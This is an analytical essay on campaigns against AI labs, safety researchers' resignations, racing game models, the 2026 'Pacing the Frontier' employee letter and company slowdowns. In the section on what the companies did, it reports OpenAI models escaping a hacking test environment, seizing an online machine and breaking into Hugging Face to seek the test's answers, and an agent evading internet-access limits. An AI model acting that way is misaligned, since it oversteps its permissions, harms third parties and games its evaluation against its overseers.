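People who already worry about AI are the most likely to listen when told their work is dangerous, so a campaign against AI research may drive out the people its organisers would most like to keep. Scott Alexander raised this worry about shaming the careful companies on Astral Codex Ten, where he named Facebook and Salesforce as the sort of firms that would overtake them. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever half-baked alignment methods existed when it built superintelligence, even if they took extra time and money. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, had said that AI would be fine and that it was irresponsible to warn people about extinction.

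A commenter on lc's post made the same argument about individuals. The commenter argued that because nobody can persuade everyone in the field to stop, the people most worried about alignment will leave, and the least worried will stay and build AGI.

lc replied that nobody who was really working on alignment at DeepMind should leave. But a researcher's good intentions didn't matter much, lc thought, if his work was bringing AGI closer. It would be odd to tell Israel to leave Iran's nuclear scientists in their jobs as a "check" on their more radical colleagues. lc linked to a DeepMind announcement about "generally capable agents" and thought it a little naive to suppose that the people who had signed it were restraining anyone.

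This is a good answer about people who do only capabilities research, but it doesn't cover someone who also delays a risky release. Outsiders rarely know who has done that.

Another commenter used the Iranian analogy to argue against lc. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had predicted from game-theoretic computer models that sanctions would destroy Iran's domestic opposition to nuclear weapons. This prediction, though not an observation, suggests that careful researchers could lose their influence without leaving, because colleagues who feel under attack may stop listening to anyone who sounds like the attackers.

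### What happens when ten careful people leave

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100 equally productive researchers, 20 of them careful, and a campaign persuades ten of the careful ones to leave. The company replaces them with ten people who are 80% as productive, only one of whom is careful. The share of careful researchers falls from 20% to 11%. Output falls by 2%, so a year's work takes about a week longer.

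If the company can't replace anyone, its output falls by 10%, and a year's work takes about 40 days longer. Ten of the remaining 90 researchers are then careful, which is also 11%. The company loses about the same share of careful people either way, so how many leavers it can replace determines how much the campaigners delay its work.

Whether the delay is worth the loss depends on what careful researchers achieve. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each careful researcher has an independent 5% chance of noticing it and getting it fixed. Twenty of them would have a 64% chance of catching it, but 11 would have only a 43% chance, which is a bad trade for a one-week delay. If each has only a 0.1% chance, because managers ignore them or because they are busy making the model more powerful, the company's chance of catching the flaw falls from 2% to about 1%. lc's reply in effect argues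 that 0.1% is closer to the truth than 5%.

The example follows one company, but the world's risk depends on the whole field. If the ten researchers join a rival, their move may not slow the field at all. If the company hires their replacements from a rival, that rival has ten vacancies to fill, and so on until some company hires from outside the field or leaves the jobs empty. A company can therefore replace its staff easily even when the field as a whole can't. Researchers who leave to do safety research elsewhere also do some good that the company's figures don't include.

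Some kinds of pressure don't depend on conscience. One of lc's readers proposed an investment index that would exclude companies the reader thought were developing unsafe AGI, including Meta and Google. An investor boycott would raise a company's costs even if its staff felt no shame, so it would not particularly punish the careful ones. But it would need many investors to take part, and Anthropic had no trouble finding investors when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

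### Whether a careful company has to race

Alexander's argument assumes that a careful company does some good by staying ahead. In her 2022 essay, Grace examined this kind of reasoning with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. If there is no disaster and only one player has built, that player takes ten units from the other. Your expected payoffs are:

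| | The other player doesn't build | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You don't build | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

A lone builder loses one unit by building and is then equally likely to gain or lose ten, for an expected value of −1. The other player loses ten units either way, to the disaster or to the builder. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, so each loses one unit by building and has an even chance of losing ten more.

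A player who expects its rival to build does better by building too, because −6 is better than −10, while a player who expects its rival to hold back does better by also holding back. Both do better when neither builds, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will stop if the other does. Alexander in effect assumed that the rival would build anyway.

Grace chose 50% only as an example, and a different chance of disaster can change the answer. If that chance is *p*, a lone builder expects 9 − 20*p*, which is more than zero when *p* is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, a player expects −1 − 10*p* from building and −10 from holding back, so building is better when *p* is below 90%. With these payoffs, a player should always build if the risk is below 45%, copy the rival if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%.

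At a risk of 10%, the top of the range Grace gives for the median machine learning researcher, this version of the game favours racing. But Grace made up the payoffs and points out that human extinction would matter far more than ten times as much as the research. If a disaster took 100 units from each player instead of ten, building alone would be worthwhile only when the risk was below about 8%, so a player who put it at 10% should go back to copying the rival. The upper limit would still be 90%, because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If two companies in a hurry are more dangerous than one, there is less reason to follow a rival who builds.

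Grace also built a more complicated model in which each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. She chose assumptions that seem to favour racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival works only on capabilities and is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory. The rival also gets half the benefit of your safety work. Even so, your best choice is to work only on safety and give up any chance of winning, because that takes the rival halfway to full safety. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and this result depends on the rival using your research, which her friends doubted would happen. But if it did, careful people could reduce the danger from a careless company without staying ahead of it.

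Even a careful company will do little good by winning the race if it doesn't know how to make its AI safe. One of lc's readers argued that the first AGI would probably determine everyone's future, so building a friendly one first was an alternative to stopping all AI research. lc replied that nobody yet knew, even in theory, how to ensure a superintelligence would be benevolent. Four years later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company still had no plan for solving that problem.

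### The departures from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had set up the team less than a year earlier to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and disbanded it after the two left. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore quotes another former member of the team, who quit because OpenAI was "prioritizing getting out newer, shinier products".

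Leike joined Anthropic that month. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August. These moves took safety-minded people away from OpenAI, as the selection argument predicts, but they strengthened a company that Alexander also counted among the careful ones. The moves probably did little to slow the field. They also weren't a response to outside pressure, since Leike left over disagreements with OpenAI's leaders.

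One departure did change a company's decision. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released most former employees from them and said it would not take back shares they had already earned. The demand was specific and easy to meet, and it didn't require OpenAI to slow down training.

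### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. Worried people moving from OpenAI to Anthropic could explain this contrast, but the two companies may always have differed, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months.

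Jacob Coxon worked on capabilities at Anthropic, so lc would have had little reason to want him to stay. But when he left, Anthropic also lost a possible safety researcher. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, but decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

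Two of his colleagues backed him publicly and kept their jobs. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers generally become more worried as they become more senior, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If Marks is right, the companies still employ worried people, some of them in charge. But that worry may not restrain the companies, which Marks said kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

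Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that he hadn't explained what the public was supposed to do. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute part of the surge in attention to company chief executives, who called for a slowdown in the same week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had supported voluntary restraint and binding rules two days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon can't take credit for all of this. The pauses in training that Nolan describes, which she attributes partly to a letter from employees, also came before Coxon's resignation.

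The speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify at a hearing in October. In November he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, while protesters called for a ban on AI that can build its own successors. The company ended the day worth $1.3 trillion. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report, quotes his view that only political action will slow the companies. His resignation drew attention to the risk, but there is no sign that it changed what Anthropic was building.

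He had given up unvested Anthropic shares, which made it harder to dismiss him as an opportunist. But he still owned OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money". He said he liked money, and he didn't promise to give the value of the shares to AI safety organisations until people had ridiculed him.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation in February 2026 was less useful to anyone who wanted to pressure Anthropic. Sharma, who had led its Safeguards Research Team, wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he didn't name a decision he objected to. He said he hoped to study poetry. Landymore suspects that some resignation letters advertise the writer or a new startup. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* named three other people who had recently left Anthropic and seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry.

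### What people inside can change

Insiders can object without resigning, but companies don't have to listen. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, accused the company in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research on AI's negative effects. He then left quietly. Landymore reports no policy change in response.

OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says the company gave each of them a different, weak reason, then claimed a larger breach of trust that it wouldn't describe. The Wall Street Journal linked the firings to an investigation into leaks. Outsiders can't tell whether the three were fired for being careful, but a company can remove careful researchers itself, even if its critics are polite.

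Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, also describes a case in which a company partly gave way. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law that would have let only the Commerce Secretary halt the training of a dangerous model, and only by going to a single court in Washington. Each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on AI safety. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. As Wiblin understood the changes, states could set standards for the people who evaluate models but still couldn't stop a company from training one. Much of the pressure seems to have come from outside the company, since Wiblin was still asking Anthropic's employees to speak up.

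He thinks such pressure works because many employees want to do the right thing and companies fear that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave. Alexander had noticed the same sensitivity but concluded that critics should be gentle. Their advice conflicts less when the demand is small. A company that publishes its safety tests to keep its staff happy barely slows down, so no careless rival takes the lead. If employees threaten to leave unless it stops training its best models, Alexander's objection applies in full. If the company could easily replace them, though, it would have little reason to fear their leaving.

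### Whether careful people should take the jobs

The selection argument is also a reason to join an AI company. In the earlier example, a careful person who turns down a job leaves it to someone who has a one in ten chance of being careful and is 80% as productive. If she accepts instead, the company gains, on average, 0.9 of a careful researcher but only 0.2 of a researcher's output. If nobody else would have filled the job, she adds a whole researcher's output. So anyone who defends taking a capabilities job by saying that somebody worse would take it is assuming that people who turn down such jobs are usually replaced.

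This calculation also assumes that careful people stay careful. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team, doubts that they do. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes leaving partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh still thinks the company selects for altruistic people. But if they believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead starts to look altruistic, and it becomes easier to compromise on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it seemed to take before Anthropic would risk falling behind. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing forward as desirable.

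Zarkesh's account comes from one former employee, and Anthropic might say it changed its strategy because the world changed. But if half the careful people who join stop being careful, the 0.9 in the example falls to 0.45. Alexander's ranking of the companies would also become less reliable over time, because the belief that a company is the careful one could help make it less careful.

Coxon wouldn't take even a safety job at Anthropic, while Hubinger and Marks stayed and said publicly how worried they were. Wiblin wants more people to object from inside, and some to quit and speak out. Grace was particularly sceptical that a caring person could do much good in the room where AI gets built. She argued that if superhuman systems will pursue their own aims, the feelings of whoever switches them on hardly matter. But she added that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

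## What AI company employees did between 2023 and 2026

When Byrnes called capabilities researchers future allies, he was predicting how they would act as well as recommending courtesy toward them. If he was right, some of them should have acted as allies by now. Individual resignations are a poor test, since a company can often replace one person. Groups of employees are harder to replace, and they acted together several times between 2023 and 2026, though the most powerful of these actions was a campaign to reinstate a chief executive.

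### The first letters

The first letter came from outside the AI companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, called on every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including well-known academics and Elon Musk, but few of them worked at the leading companies. Some people who worried about AI feared the letter would make researchers hurry to finish before a law could stop them. No company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

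In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did many of their staff. The statement contained no specific demands, so a chief executive could sign it and continue to approve training runs.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to EA. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and he was back within a week. A reader of thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post about a later letter, gave the OpenAI letter as an example of the kind that works, because it put pressure on the people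 running the employees' own company. The employees had a specific demand, another job to go to, and shares whose value depended on the outcome. They had shown that they could overrule a board that included directors close to the safety movement.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. Neel Nanda was the only current employee who signed under his own name. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to support "a culture of open criticism", but accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets. OpenAI had already started releasing former staff from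 such agreements after Kokotajlo refused to sign one, so the letter had little to do with that change.

Three months later, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so some signers were publicly contradicting their employers. Newsom vetoed the bill.

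### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter to the American government, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) they write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, which might make AI improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition pushes every company and country not to slow down alone.

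The letter's only request is that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI development. The signers don't say what the tools are. Governance tools would presumably include agreements between countries, and technical tools would include ways to check that everyone is keeping those agreements. thezvi's post mentions MIRI research which found that somebody else can exactly reproduce the numbers inside a model if a company reports enough detail about the computation. An inspector might use this to catch a company that lied about what it was running.

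The signers don't ask the government to slow anything down now. They don't say how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone used the tools, or who would decide. They also make no promises themselves, so an employee could sign and still work on any model, however dangerous, and oppose any proposed slowdown. The letter contains no demands for the companies either. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, but he said so in a personal comment beside the letter.

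Fortune (2026) describes the request more accurately than some other news reports, saying that the staff wanted help to build the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, makes the request sound stronger by saying that they urged the government to slow the pace of development.

thezvi thought the organisers had worded the letter very skilfully. They had separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, had written "pace" where others would have written "pause", and had not spelled out the danger of extinction. People with very different opinions could therefore sign. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think AI was yet advancing dangerously fast. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing it deliberately might do more harm than good, but that a planned attempt would be better than a panicked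 one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want "an indefinite ban on AI development".

Soares called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024", but thought it still softened the truth. He would have preferred it to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. thezvi also preferred his wording, but accepted the milder version because the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. Soares had argued in 2025 that even 12 respected people at one company could make it thinkable there to ask governments to shut down every AI company. The organisers gathered nearly a hundred times that many signatures for a letter that asked for much less.

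In 2025, Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees ever publicly called for a ban. He signed the 2026 letter, and wrote that making sure the option of a slower pace existed was "obviously good". His prediction was about a ban, so the letter doesn't disprove it. The number of people who sign a letter depends on what it commits them to as well as on what they believe. The 2026 letter had about ten times as many signatures as the one supporting SB 1047, but the companies had grown, and signing it didn't require anyone to contradict their employer.

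### Who signed, and what they risked

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories from the day of publication, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 worked at smaller AI firms or at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The total later reached at least 1,324, according to Willison. thezvi reproduces an estimate, made the same evening from LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. These percentages are rough, and the staff numbers include recruiters and salespeople, a few of whom signed.

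Most employees hadn't signed, even at Anthropic, but many of those who did were people lc had wanted to reach in 2022. They included Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research at OpenAI; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Leo Gao, who had argued with lc at EleutherAI, also signed, and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

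Signing the letter was fairly safe for employees, because Amodei signed too and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The companies' approval makes the letter weaker evidence that employees were willing to oppose their employers. Employees who sign the same letter as their chief executive are hardly rebelling, so *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) overstates the conflict when it describes a revolt led by elite researchers.

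Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may just have disliked publicity. The organisers also published everyone's signatures together, so nobody had to speak first. Schulman said the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at all the companies, in China as well as America, saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

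Talking to outsiders about the technology was riskier. That September, a news article described a design for OpenAI's Astra model that was said to improve performance but make more of its reasoning invisible to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of passing details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October.

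OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. The three denied breaking any rules. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. If any of the three did pass on a secret design, even the terms of the "Right to Warn" letter might not have protected them. Wang had written that "we need to have a real slowdown option" and had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it too, so OpenAI is unlikely to have fired her for signing.

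The dismissals may still have made the researchers' colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. By November, employees were criticising their companies more sharply, but anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relies on more than two dozen sources. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. This is better evidence of dissent than the July letter, but readers can't tell how many employees agree, and they can't check the sources' claims about models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

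### What the companies did

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had more or less adopted Alexander's 2022 argument that a careful company shouldn't let careless ones overtake it. Amodei could sign the July letter without contradicting this policy, because the letter says that companies find it hard to slow down alone.

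OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions relaxed, when they escaped the test environment. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they exploited an unknown flaw in the software between that environment and the internet and took over a machine that was online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to check whether it had the answers to the test.

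In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Inc. Russia reported that on 18 November OpenAI acknowledged temporary halts and said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more work to meet the company's safety standards.

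Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and eventually cooperation between countries. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes him as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic acted on the first proposal in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", though they wouldn't see the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a similar trial with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, but METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

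Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei, suggesting in mid-September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. He mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta had declined to comment on the July letter, although its chief scientist signed it. The Muse delay is a fair challenge to the letter, whose signers stress that companies are under pressure not to slow down alone. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all delayed something without an agreement, though a delay of a few weeks doesn't show that a company would accept falling behind its competitors.

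On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also move more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related work and try waiting 14 days before using its newest models to build more powerful ones, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Amodei wanted a law that made every developer wait 60 to 90 days and let the government temporarily stop development. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day calling for limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people.

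### Why employees and companies moved in 2026

If years of friendly outreach had led employees to sign the letter, concern should have grown gradually and been greatest where people had heard the arguments longest. Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google's, which fits the second prediction, but Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, so the difference may come from hiring. Outreach doesn't explain why so many people signed in July 2026 rather than a year earlier. It may explain why they knew what to ask for, because many of their comments repeat arguments that safety people had been making for a decade about self-improving machines and races between developers. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, also helped to organise the letter, so friendly relations with outsiders were useful in practice.

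If public pressure caused the changes, they should have come soon after protests or elections, especially at the companies protesters had targeted. The Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic took place four months before the letter, and none of the 70 comments in akrolsmir's copy mentions a protest. Employees might not admit that protesters had influenced them, but the dates are no evidence of it either. Public pressure is a more plausible explanation for the detailed laws Amodei proposed in November. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections and the public was increasingly worried about AI, which made safety laws more likely, and a company that expects a law has a reason to propose one it can accept. But Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, so the elections can at most explain the timing of his detailed proposals.

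The break-in probably didn't inspire the letter, though its timing is the most suggestive. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack only a week before the letter appeared. If the attack had caused the letter, many signers should have mentioned it and asked for protection against escaping models. Only one of the 70 mentioned it, a data engineer at Meta who called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". The letter is about automated research, and Anthropic had already published research in June that pointed to the need for tools to pace AI development. The break-in may still have brought in more signatures, and it is a much more likely cause of the pauses. OpenAI paused training within weeks of the attack and again after another agent misbehaved, and Altman said on the day of the letter that society might need time to "harden" itself against the new capabilities.

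Signers wrote mostly about the speed of AI progress and about a race or competitive pressure, and about a third of the comments mention each. Several describe changes in their own work. Joseph wrote that models did more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier, but now gave Claude instructions and let it run the experiments. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years measuring what AI could do and was still shocked by the recent pace. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whose remark thezvi reproduces, said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder.

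If faster progress caused the change, people at several companies should have become worried at about the same time, including those who build the models and those whose employers had suffered no break-in. That happened, and faster progress also explains why the letter concentrates on automated research. It doesn't explain why the letter came out in that particular week, but the organisers had to choose some date. The comments are weaker evidence than they look, because people who sign a letter about the pace of AI will naturally mention it, and only about 6% of the signers left a comment. Still, Joseph and Cloud were reporting what they saw at work, which is more informative than a general statement of concern.

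Companies acting out of commercial interest would support limits on everyone and avoid limits on themselves alone. Anthropic's change of policy in February fits this pattern, as does both companies' support for a letter that required nothing of them. Amodei has also backed tighter controls on chip sales to China, and Anthropic wants a crackdown on rivals that train models on the outputs of other companies' models. Both measures would help Anthropic, though Amodei defends the chip controls on national security grounds. Anthropic's draft federal law fits too. Wiblin wasn't sure it would let the government halt training even if there were a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year. But he could see a less selfish motive, since some members of the Trump administration were hostile to Anthropic and might have used a broader power to punish it.

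The explanation that warnings about AI are marketing fits the employees less well. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do". That statement seems unlikely to help sell Claude, though one anonymous colleague complained that politicians still suspected the warnings were marketing.

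The delays are even harder to explain by profit. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead. The company had also sold shares to the public only two weeks earlier, so it had a strong incentive to impress investors. Its shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement, but they had fallen the week before and may have risen for other reasons. Amodei said Anthropic might wait longer if its safeguards still weren't good enough, so its decision in January will be more informative than the announcement.
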